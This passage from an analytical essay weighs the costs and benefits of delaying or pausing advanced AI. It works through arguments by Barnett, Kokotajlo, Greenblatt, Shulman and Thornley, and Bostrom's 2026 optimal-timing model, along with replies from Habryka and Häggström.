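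Matthew Barnett, the optimist about AI whose partial commitment to strong longtermism came up earlier, has listed four assumptions behind this argument:

- Value rises in proportion to resources, so settling two galaxies is twice as good as settling one.
- People alive today are replaceable. If they all died painlessly and others carried on their work, nothing of moral importance would be lost.
- A delay does not change how good the eventual civilisation will be.
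- Welfare in the distant future counts as much as welfare now.

He thinks the assumption about the eventual civilisation has weak factual support. Many people who fear AI say that human values are fragile and that a machine could easily get them slightly wrong. If so, a million years of cultural and biological change could also leave humanity's descendants far from anything we would value. This is a good objection to a million-year delay, but it matters much less for a twenty-year delay.

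The result also depends heavily on the discount rate. At 0.1% a year, a delay of *T* years loses about 0.1% × *T* of the future's value, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only ten years. Barnett favours a small discount for the practical reason that forecasts become less reliable further into the future. A longtermist can reply that the probabilities should already account for this uncertainty, so a discount would count it twice.

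### The bar for people alive today

On the person-affecting test from the first section, a policy is worth its cost if Δ*p* × *N* > *C*, where *N* is the number of people alive and *C* is the cost in lives. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. If advanced AI would have saved all of these people, a delay of *T* years costs 0.007 × *T* × *N* lives. The population cancels out, which leaves

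Δ*p* > 0.007 × *T*

On the person-affecting view, a delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points for each year it lasts. A reduction of one percentage point would justify a delay of up to about 1.4 years.

| Cut in extinction risk | Longest delay if only people now alive count | Longest delay on Bostrom's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 percentage points | half a day | 10,000 years |
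| 0.1 percentage points | 7 weeks | 1 million years |
| 1 percentage point | 1.4 years | 10 million years |
| 10 percentage points | 14 years | 100 million years |

The person-affecting column depends on several assumptions, and most of them make delay look more expensive than it may be.

The biggest assumption is that AI would end most deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay to AI moves the cures back by a year whether they take one year to develop or twenty, so a lag between AI and the cures matters less than the share of deaths that AI would prevent. If AI would prevent only half of them, a reduction in risk of one percentage point would justify a delay of nearly three years. If ordinary medical research would soon have found the same cures, a delay would lead to far fewer additional deaths.

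The calculation also treats every death as an equal loss. That is reasonable if AI would cure ageing, since an 80-year-old and a child would both have very long lives ahead of them. If AI would merely improve medicine, most of the people who died during a delay would be old and would lose only a few years. If they lost ten years each, and the average victim of a catastrophe lost forty, reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of nearly six years.

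Some omissions work in the other direction. The calculation leaves out the wealth and comfort that AI might bring to people who would have survived anyway, and any harm done in enforcing the delay. It also holds the death rate at 0.7%, although the world's population is ageing. In one calculation Barnett used an average of 68 million deaths a year over the coming decade, which is about 0.83% of the population and brings the 1.4 years down to 1.2. Finally, the calculation assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone. (Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence relaxes several of these assumptions.)

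One further correction matters for the debate about p(doom). The people who die during a delay lose their chance of a cure only if AI would have gone well. Let *p* be the risk of extinction without a delay. A living person's chance of surviving to benefit from AI is then 1 − *p* without the delay and (1 − 0.007*T*)(1 − *p* + Δ*p*) with it. The two are equal when

Δ*p* = (1 − *p*) × 0.007*T* / (1 − 0.007*T*)

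Someone whose p(doom) is 10% would accept a one-year delay only if it cut the risk by at least about 0.6 percentage points, and a ten-year delay only if it cut the risk by about 6.8 points, or two-thirds of the total. For someone whose p(doom) is 80%, the required cuts are about 0.14 and 1.5 points, so a ten-year delay would need to remove only about a fiftieth of the risk. Their requirements can differ this much even if they care about exactly the same people.

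### The argument over a one-year pause

Barnett made a similar point in April 2024, in a LessWrong discussion of a post against regulating AI. Another participant had said that people with a p(doom) of 10% and those above 80% used to be natural allies, but might no longer be. Rules strict enough to satisfy the more worried group might cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments turned out to be worse than companies at alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend. In the terms used here, Δ*p* could be negative.

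Barnett agreed and added a moral reason. He said the difference between 10% and 80% matters a lot to people who "aren't fully committed to longtermism". At 10%, he argued, rules that appreciably delay AI have a large chance of causing the early deaths of people alive today, including one's family and friends. He did not want to sacrifice everyone he loved for a slightly better chance of preserving the species.

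Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to the mention of longtermism, saying that the word in its ordinary sense doesn't imply that nothing besides the long-term future has substantial value. Barnett replied that he was a longtermist in that sense and had meant the strong version. His claim was therefore that strong longtermists with a low p(doom) can support long delays that other people with the same p(doom) should reject. The table supports this claim.

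Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would bring roughly half the benefit of a ten-year pause and raise the chance of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. On those figures, he thought a pause made sense even for the sake of an elderly relative who might survive cancer if there were no pause. Barnett answered that his own p(doom) was not much higher than 10%, so it was hard for any policy to have an effect that large. He took the annual death rate of 0.7% as the bar for a one-year pause and found it plausible that a pause could clear it, but he was sceptical of the ways people said a pause would help.

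Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, accepted 0.7% as the threshold for people who mostly care about helping those now alive, except those who take seriously either cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) or arguments that we live in a simulation. He thought a one-year pause starting right around AGI would plausibly beat that threshold even if he were much more optimistic about alignment.

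None of them had measured the effect of a pause, and Kokotajlo called his figure an initial guess. But they agreed on the method and, roughly, on the threshold a pause would have to meet. Two of them thought a short pause at the right moment would probably meet it, and the third thought it might. Their disagreement over a one-year pause was mostly about facts.

Kokotajlo's guess also shows why a supporter of a short pause might reject a long one. Someone who counts only living people should extend a pause as long as the next year would cut the risk by at least about 0.7 percentage points, so nine extra years would have to cut it by about 6.3 points. Suppose a one-year pause cuts the risk by 10 points and a ten-year pause cuts it by 20. The nine extra years then cut it by 10 points, which is enough to justify them. If both cuts are half as large, the extra years cut the risk by only 5 points,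 which is not enough, although the first year is still easily justified. On Bostrom's calculation, the pause should continue until the next year would cut the risk by less than a ten-millionth of a point.

That difference matters most for an indefinite pause. Under the definition given earlier, such a pause delays AI by more than ten years, so by the simple formula it must cut the risk by more than seven percentage points to be worth it for people alive today. That seems possible if p(doom) is 50%, but it is impossible if p(doom) is 5%, because the risk can then fall by at most five points.

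One participant raised the issue of consent, arguing that whoever builds AGI gambles with everyone else's life for the sake of longer lives and is therefore an aggressor, whereas nobody is to blame for people growing old and dying. Barnett replied that most people would benefit, not just the builder. He added that whoever forcibly stops AI also makes a decision for everybody, since people who might have lived then die of old age.

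The bar of 0.7 points is based on Barnett's position in this dispute, because it treats a death from ageing and a death caused by AI as equally bad. Many people think exposing others to a deadly risk is worse than failing to save them, so they could accept a longer delay than the formula allows without giving any weight to future generations.

### Barnett's case against the longtermist argument

Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, wrote an essay rejecting the longtermist argument against accelerating AI. His first objection is that nobody can credibly claim to know what an AI policy will do over billions of years. He points out that experts have plenty of data on housing policy and still disagree about what a given rule will do over twenty or thirty years. He adds that hardly anyone would accept a catastrophic war in return for calculated benefits over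 the next billion years.

Longtermists have answered a general version of this objection by pointing out that extinction is permanent. Barnett's second objection is to that answer. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would probably leave nobody from Earth to settle the galaxies. AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably still exist, and they could build a civilisation and settle the galaxies in our place. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but it would not destroy the astronomical future that Bostrom's argument is about. So he thinks the choice should depend on how many living people AI might kill and how many it might save.

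The force of this objection depends on how good the AI civilisation would be. Let *a* be its value as a fraction of the value of the human future it replaced. The impersonal test becomes

Δ*p* × (*N* + (1 − *a*)*F*) > *C*

where *F* is again the number of future people at stake. If *F* is 10¹⁴ and the AI civilisation would be 90% as good as ours, its arrival still loses the equivalent of 10¹³ lives, over a thousand times the present population. The loss of future value falls below the loss of the eight billion people now alive only if *a* is above 0.9999. It is therefore not enough for Barnett to show that an AI civilisation would be fairly good. He has to show that we have no reason to expect it to be worse than a human one.

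One reply is that AI systems might not be conscious. Their civilisation could then be technologically advanced but contain nobody to enjoy it, which Bostrom once described as "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this reply is confused because it assumes, without justification, that biological brains have some special quality that sophisticated computers will lack. He may be right, but even some doubt about AI consciousness should lower a longtermist's value for *a*. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI systems have no experiences, and that their civilisation would otherwise be as good as ours, should set *a* at 0.9.

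Another respondent grants that AI systems may be conscious but argues that their values could be alien, in which case they would fill the galaxies with things of little worth. Barnett answers that their values might turn out to be better than ours, and that the evidence for this is about as good as the evidence for the opposite. One commenter responded that psychological traits matter as well as values, and that some traits, such as those that make it hard to form peaceful coalitions, seem worse than others on almost any view. The commenter thought this a reason to pause and study what we are creating, even if the interests of AI systems count as much as ours.

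Barnett answered that if we know nothing about the values AI will develop, our ignorance supports delay no more than acceleration. This works against someone who defends delay simply because the future is uncertain, but less well against someone who expects research during the delay to reduce the uncertainty, because a society that has waited can still go ahead with AI.

Barnett thinks we would learn little from research during a pause. In his view, planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer mainly because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed the next version. But society could survive the failures of those technologies, and it is much less clear that people could learn in the same way how to prevent a failure that kills everyone.

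Finally, Barnett demands that supporters of delay show it would put civilisation on a permanently better course, which he considers an extraordinarily strong claim. If AI will eventually run the world anyway, a pause that only moves the date would not matter over billions of years. Supporters could answer that the first superintelligent systems might keep the values they start with, so a few extra years of preparation could matter forever. That claim about how AI develops may be false. But by Bostrom's arithmetic, a useless ten-year delay loses only one hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, so even a very small chance of a lasting improvement would outweigh the loss. Barnett would reply that the delay is a great loss to the people who die during it, and that its effect on the far future could just as easily be bad.

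He would give up one year of progress for a ten-point cut in extinction risk, but not ten years for a one-point cut, because "nearly a billion" people who might otherwise have been saved would die in that decade. That figure is too high. About 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 62 million a year and 620 million over ten years. His own figure of 68 million a year, from another discussion, gives 680 million.

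The mistake doesn't change the result. A one-point cut in the risk would save, in expectation, about 80 million of the people now alive, far fewer than 620 million. The one-year delay would lose about 62 million lives and save about 800 million. Elsewhere, Barnett has said he would refuse a five-year delay for a cut of 0.001 points, but for ten points he would seriously consider supporting the pause and might campaign for it loudly. All four answers are consistent with the 0.7-point threshold.

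Barnett also distinguishes two kinds of advocate. Some support a policy because they think it would reduce existential risk by a moderate or large amount, and he is happy to argue with them about the evidence. Others support it because they think even a tiny reduction outweighs every other consideration, and he rejects their ethics. Critics who blame longtermism for extreme proposals are describing the second kind. Finding out how common they are would require knowing how much risk reduction each advocate expects.

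### The case for AI safety without longtermism

Several writers within effective altruism have argued that people don't need longtermism to take AI risk seriously. Scott Alexander's *Long-termism vs existential risk* (April 2022), for example, cited Cotra's estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, and concluded that unaligned AI might kill anyone under about fifty, along with everyone they know.

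Alexander also doubted that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists would often choose differently. To find a case where they would, he had to imagine choosing between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for people alive today, and only a longtermist clearly prefers trying to prevent the war. He thought nobody ever faces such a choice. He also calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which the best global health charities could save for $30 million. He argued that $30 million spent on existential risk could probably achieve much better odds than that, so longtermist and short-termist donors should fund the same work.

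His examples are about donations, where the alternative is giving to another charity. Delaying AI is different because the delay itself may lead to deaths. In his reply on the same page, MacAskill warned that people who are not longtermists might notice how much good AI could do for the present generation, judge the risk small by comparison and become accelerationists. He called this a common view in Silicon Valley.

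Another commenter there imagined an AI that would probably bring a wonderful future but had a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone. Waiting a hundred years would cut that chance to one in a quadrillion. The commenter thought that a short-termist would launch and a longtermist would wait. But by Bostrom's arithmetic the longtermist should launch too, because a century's delay loses a ten-millionth of a billion-year future, far more than the trillionth that waiting would save. The example works if the starting risk is one in a million, because waiting would then be worthwhile on Bostrom's view, even though nearly everyone now alive would die before the launch.

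Neel Nanda, who studies what happens inside AI models, had argued shortly before Alexander that introductions to effective altruism should leave out longtermism. He thought a 1% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within one's lifetime, together with a 0.1% chance that an engineered pandemic does, was enough to justify the actions that effective altruists mostly recommend.

Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a similar argument for governments and put dollar figures on it. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least five billion people. If the risk is the same in every decade, an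 American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such an event within ten years, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then cost a programme of vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research at less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and they calculate its value in four steps:

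1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Because the benefit might come only after ten years, they discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

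About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. The programme therefore pays for itself even if one gives no weight to future generations or the rest of the world. The weak point is the 0.1-point reduction. Shulman and Thornley defend it mainly by arguing that the programme would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of the worlds that fit our evidence. Still, a cut of about 0.06 points would cover the cost, and their best estimate is 0.5 points.

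At most about $10 billion of the money would go to research on AI safety and governance, and none would fund a pause. Cutting risk by 0.1 percentage points can justify spending $400 billion, but by the person-affecting standard it justifies only about seven weeks of delay. The case for AI safety without longtermism is therefore much stronger for research, testing and oversight than for delaying AI.

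Shulman and Thornley also partly agree with the critics of longtermism. They say the standard longtermist argument "overshoots", because it would have governments impose extreme sacrifices on the present generation for minute reductions in risk. Their examples include higher taxes, cuts to pensions and medical care, and underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. A government that followed the argument might also slow down technologies that pose only very small risks, which could deprive people of cures. They think no democracy would put up with such a policy for long. They want longtermists to commit to ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics, and believe this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the longtermist policy would.

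Ord disagreed that the argument overshoots. On many moral views, he said, it is especially bad for one generation to end humanity, and the reasons can include what people owe the past as well as the value of the future. Shulman and Thornley partly allow for this, since they would let governments pay for things like refuges if citizens want to fund them out of concern for later generations.

Barnett applied Nanda's argument to a pause in AI development. Barnett assumed a 2% chance of existential catastrophe from AI and supposed, optimistically, that a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause would then save each living person from a 1% chance of death, but about 680 million lives would be lost, or 8.3% of the world's population. Even a two-year pause with the same effect would lose more lives than it could be expected to save. Barnett concluded that Nanda's claim had been true when Nanda made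 it, but had become false if effective altruists now recommended pausing AI.

Nanda largely conceded the point, agreeing that long pauses look like a much greater sacrifice to someone who isn't a longtermist, and that his argument does not support a long pause for a small reduction in risk. He added that few people had been calling for a pause when he wrote, and that most of what the community does, such as safety research and better monitoring, involves much less of a trade-off. His own estimate of the risk was higher than the 1% in his argument, which made him more favourable to a pause even on person-affecting grounds, but he doubted that governments would sustain one for more than six to twenty-four months.

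He also questioned whether many people really hold a person-affecting view. Most are not utilitarians, he said, and many accept death from old age as natural but would think it terrible for humanity to end, because of their children, their grandchildren and whatever they hope to leave behind. The formula can include this attitude. If someone thinks extinction is *k* times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, the condition becomes

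*k* × Δ*p* > 0.007 × *T*

A person needs a *k* of just over 7 to accept a ten-year delay that cuts the risk by one percentage point, the trade that Barnett refused. Bostrom's calculation implies a *k* of about seven million. Many parents and grandparents who have never heard of longtermism might well accept a *k* of 10, so support for a ten-year delay, even for an expected cut of only one point, is poor evidence that someone is a strong longtermist.

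## Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence

"Astronomical Waste" counts every future life and concludes that millions of years of delay would be worth accepting for safety. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the people now alive count. This makes it a useful test of the critics' claim that only longtermists have reason to accept long delays. If that claim is correct, long delays should not be optimal in the paper's model.

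Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have an operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but waiting for a better surgeon means living with a risk of death that adds up month by month. He rejects the popular comparison to Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people a day would still die of disease, ageing and other causes if nobody built superintelligence.

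### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the model allows two choices: launch superintelligence today, or never. Bostrom assumes that without it the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch goes well, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and people live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. When the probability of that is *x*, launching gives the longer life expectancy if

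(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The limit is so high because the potential gain in lifespan is large. If superintelligence raised average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%. A commenter discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong suspected that only billionaires would get the longer lives. If one person in ten got them, average remaining life after a successful launch would be 176 years and the limit would be about 77%.

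Most people would not choose by life expectancy alone. Bostrom agrees that few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately, and in later versions of his model each extra year is worth less than the one before. When another commenter took the 97% figure as a level of risk Bostrom would accept, Bostrom replied that it describes only when a launch raises life expectancy and leaves out many things that matter.

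### The best time to launch

Safety research may lower the risk of launching over time, so the more realistic choice is how long to wait before launch. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, *L* the life expectancy after a successful launch, *p* the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and *r* the rate at which research reduces that risk.

Waiting has two benefits. People get more ordinary life, at a rate of one year per year, and the risk falls by *rp* a year, which is worth *rpL* years of life. The cost is that a fraction *m*₀ of people die each year before the launch, and each of them loses a chance of 1 − *p* of living another *L* years. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

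1 + *rpL* > *m*₀(1 − *p*)*L*

and the time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀*L* − 1) / ((*r* + *m*₀)*L*)

Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, the constant death rate that leaves people 40 years on average, and *L* at 1,400. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the continuous rate *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and *p*\* comes to 18.6%. The wait from a starting risk of *p*₀ is

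ln(*p*₀/*p*\*) / *r*

This gives waits of 8.1 months from a risk of 20% and 9.4 years from a risk of 50%, matching those in the paper.

At launch, the risk is still falling by almost two percentage points a year. Under Bostrom's formula, another year of delay is therefore justified only if it lowers the risk by nearly three times Barnett's threshold of 0.7 points.

In the model, the longest waits come when safety research is slow but still fast enough to be worth waiting for. If research removed 90% of the risk each year, the best wait with a starting risk of 50% would be only 1.7 years, since little danger would remain by then. If research removed 1% a year, launching immediately would be best, because many people would die before the research made much difference.

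### Long delays without future people

Bostrom then adds a discount rate of 3% a year, because many people care less about their own distant future than about next year. At that rate, the 40 years that people expect without superintelligence are worth about 18 years of life today, and the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth about 33. With no safety progress, a launch is therefore worthwhile only if the risk is below about 44%, so at a risk of 50% it is best never to launch.

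The waits below are from the LessWrong posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of risk removed each year | Discount rate | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | None | None | None |
| None | 3% | None | Never launch | Never launch |
| 1% | 0% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 1% | 3% | None | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| 10% | 0% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
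| 10% | 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 50% | 0% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The posting also gives the wrong figure for a 95% risk with 1% progress and no discounting, repeating the 14.3 years from the 80% column. A commenter who rebuilt the model got about 31.4 years, which is also what the formula gives. The posting still had the mistake and the label "Version 1.0" in the summer of 2026.

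Someone who thinks AI would probably kill everyone, and who expects safety research to make little progress, can therefore support a long or permanent ban out of concern for living people alone. A wait of 75.8 years would outlast most of them, so for them it is close to a permanent ban. Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of disaster, meets the first condition, and he and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But high risk alone does not justify a long wait. Even at a risk of 99%, the best wait is under five years if research removes half the remaining risk every year.

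The "never" result at 50% is also sensitive to how good life would be after a successful launch. If it would be twice as good as life now, the limit with no safety progress rises from 44% to about 72%, and if it would be ten times as good, to about 94%. This is because, with a 3% discount rate, the quality of life over the next few decades matters more than living for a few more centuries.

The model gives critics of long pauses more support when the starting risk is lower. At a starting risk of 20%, no wait in the table is longer than 2.6 years. Someone who estimates the risk at 20% and still wants AI stopped for decades needs a reason from outside the model, which could be concern for future generations.

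### How age changes the answer

These waits also depend on a death rate that is much too high for the near future. A constant rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, would mean over 200 million deaths a year worldwide, while Bostrom's own figure for daily deaths comes to about 0.75% of the population a year. The real rate is lower because most deaths come in old age and most people aren't old. Using a realistic rate would greatly change the best time to launch, but not the now-or-never result, which uses only the average of 40 years.

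The following figures are recalculations that do not appear in the paper. With a death rate of 0.7% and the other assumptions unchanged, *p*\* falls from 18.6% to about 5.6%, and the wait from a 20% risk rises from eight months to about 12 years. A constant 0.7% rate understates deaths because the people now alive will age. At that rate, they would live another 143 years on average. A reasonable compromise is a rate that starts at 0.7% and rises by about 4% a year, which gives them roughly the 40 more years that Bostrom assumes.

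| Yearly death rate before launch | Risk at launch | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, as in the paper | 18.6% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 0.7% | 5.6% | 12 years | 21 years |
| 0.7%, rising by 4% a year | 8% to 10% | 9 years | 15 years |

*(All rows assume that research removes 10% of the risk each year, with no discounting.)*

The correction matters less in the fuller versions of the model. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, moving from 2.5% to a constant 0.7% lengthens the wait from zero to 2.6 years if the starting risk is 20%, and from 6.7 to about 11 years if it is 50%. Even so, the person-affecting view allows longer delays than those in Bostrom's tables, provided that safety research can keep removing a tenth of the risk every year for a decade or more.

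Bostrom discusses age separately from his timing formulas. He points out that old and sick people have more to gain from an early launch because they may not survive a delay, and that poor people have less to lose. Giving extra weight to whoever is worst off would therefore tend to shorten the wait. The main exception he considers is the idea that a life is complete at about seventy and further years add little. On that view, the young have a lot to lose from a risky launch and the old have little to gain, so the wait becomes much longer. He rejects this view, partly because in a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

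Under his formula, people's interests diverge widely. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so for now almost any fall in the launch risk is worth waiting for. For someone with a 10% chance of dying each year, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to about 50%.

### A short pause near the end

Bostrom expects safety research to progress quickly once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work, and then to slow as they run out of problems they know how to solve. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months after AGI exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year from then on. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years, and by less than a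 quarter of what is left over the next five.

He then asks how long to pause between having AGI and releasing it. If AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best pause of about nine months for a risk today of 20%, 1.3 years for 50%, and five years for 95%. These figures account for discounting, a better quality of life and diminishing returns to extra years.

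If people could also choose when AGI arrives, then in the model, at a 50% risk, they should build it immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This part of the paper conflicts most with calls to stop AI now. It depends on his assumption that a year of research on the finished system removes much more risk than a year of research on weaker ones. The assumption is plausible, but the rates are illustrations and nobody has measured them.

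Bostrom also considers what happens if researchers do not know how dangerous the system is but can test it. A system with a 30% chance of killing everyone has a 30% chance of failing each test, and the developers decide after each result whether to launch or keep working. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to three and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, with a slightly higher risk at launch. A pause whose end depends on test results therefore does better than one with a fixed end date, as long as the people in charge act on the results.

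### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom says that the model alone does not support any particular policy, because nobody has full control over when superintelligence arrives. The model also leaves out considerations that he thinks are important but hard to handle, such as the moral status of digital minds. On LessWrong he advised readers not to dwell on the specific numbers. His main conclusion is that people now alive would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the working paper he writes that this "becomes clear", but in the LessWrong version only that it "becomes plausible".

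Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance dangerously fast once it ends. A short pause could also become permanent without anyone intending it, because each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge may be young and healthy enough to prefer another delay.

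The danger of a pause depends on who carries it out. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leading companies are only a few months apart. A government moratorium could last longer, but it could also remain in force after it was no longer needed. A worldwide prohibition with strict inspection carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere, and enforcing it could lead towards global totalitarianism. Without strict inspection, development might continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. He sees more promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period.

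One supporter of a pause replied in the LessWrong discussion that much of this list describes failed pauses. The supporter argued that a successful pause would also halt progress in chips and algorithms, and would end once there was wide agreement that AI was safe. This is a fair point about what advocates want, but a government deciding whether to attempt a pause still has to consider how likely the attempt is to fail, just as a company deciding whether to launch has to consider how likely its safety work is to fail.

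### Leaving out future people

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to using the person-affecting view at all. He compared it to advising someone who wants to live and doesn't care how many others die, and called that outlook "deeply sociopathic". He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

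He also complained that Bostrom states conclusions as if they held on every view. For example, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only if future people don't count.

Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct and would not endorse it after considering everything. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, or one group of delegates in a "moral parliament", and that philosophers should work out what each part implies. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, so his earlier papers on existential risk were even further from ordinary politics.

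Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from caring nothing about whether humanity ends. Governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and he was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if people now alive lived out happy lives. This is a strong reply, because even if Bostrom is right that governments give distant generations little weight, his model gives them no weight at all.

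The commenter who found the error in the table also tested how much concern for future generations changes the result. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for all future generations would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would be about 6%. Even a modest concern for humanity's future, far short of strong longtermism, can therefore greatly lengthen the wait.

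The same commenter pointed out that, in the model, a 50% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as a certainty that half of all people die. The expected deaths are equal, but in the second case humanity survives. The commenter argued that most people would find it monstrous to kill half the world to lengthen the lives of the rest, and that the gamble with everyone's lives seems worse. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technological progress to continue. He added that some people also object to such unequal outcomes, even if everyone faced the same chance of dying.

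### Other routes to longer lives

Several commenters argued that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes superintelligence look like the only escape from old age. One asked why Bostrom gave no probabilities for advances in biotechnology over the next 20 to 40 years, which might keep many people alive until AI was safer. Others asked why he did not mention cryonics, since far fewer lives would be lost to a delay if cryonics works.

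The paper considers better medicine only as a variation on the main model. If a breakthrough cut death rates to their post-launch level as soon as AGI existed, the best pause in one of Bostrom's scenarios with an 80% risk would rise from 6.3 years to 18. With a discount rate of 1.5%, it would be 33.8 years. The paper doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so readers can't tell how much the possibility should lengthen the pause today.

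In reply, Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile. He thought existing cryonics methods might already preserve people well enough, but that very few people sign up and the social obstacles are formidable. Longevity research has been slow, though he hoped AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He saw this as a further reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

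### Preferences and consent

Jan Kulveit, another participant, thought the paper took too narrow a view even of the people now alive, who also want things besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, such as happy lives for their children or a world that does not end. Bostrom replied that the paper covers concern for children. Grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may want an earlier launch to save their parents and grandparents, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end needed a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside and which "might never get done".

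The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this choice of what to publish first a serious fault. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls Bostrom's statement that he is only exploring one perspective "a kind of deniability clause". Häggström argues that it lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies that readers may take from the paper, while the analysis that might oppose them is postponed to a future that may never come. Häggström says Bostrom greatly influenced his thinking about AI, and he now dreads policymakers using the paper as a guide.

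He is particularly alarmed that the model can favour an immediate launch at a risk of 95%. This criticism is fair to the simplest version, which has no discounting and no safety progress, but not to the paper's fuller models. In the corresponding tables with a 3% discount rate, the answer is never to launch, even if life afterwards would be ten times as good.

Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom does not mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. He suspects that ordinary people would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He considers it unacceptably paternalistic to override them on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests.

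On the question of who should decide, Bostrom replied to Kulveit that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery and can still use an analysis of the risks. He also expected that the real decision about AI would come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a patient who agrees to an operation risks only his own life, while whoever launches superintelligence also risks the life of the healthy 20-year-old, who would lose almost nothing by waiting.

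## Surveys of effective altruists

Testing the claim that strong longtermists are overrepresented in effective altruism requires knowing how common they are there. Most of the evidence comes from the EA Survey. According to the EA Forum's entry *Effective Altruism Survey*, Rethink Charity ran the first one in 2014, and Rethink Priorities runs it now. The entry describes the survey as annual, but there was none in 2016, and full surveys have come every two years since 2020. The latest appears to be the 2024 survey. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises its results, and a reader asked in the comments why there had been no survey in 2025.

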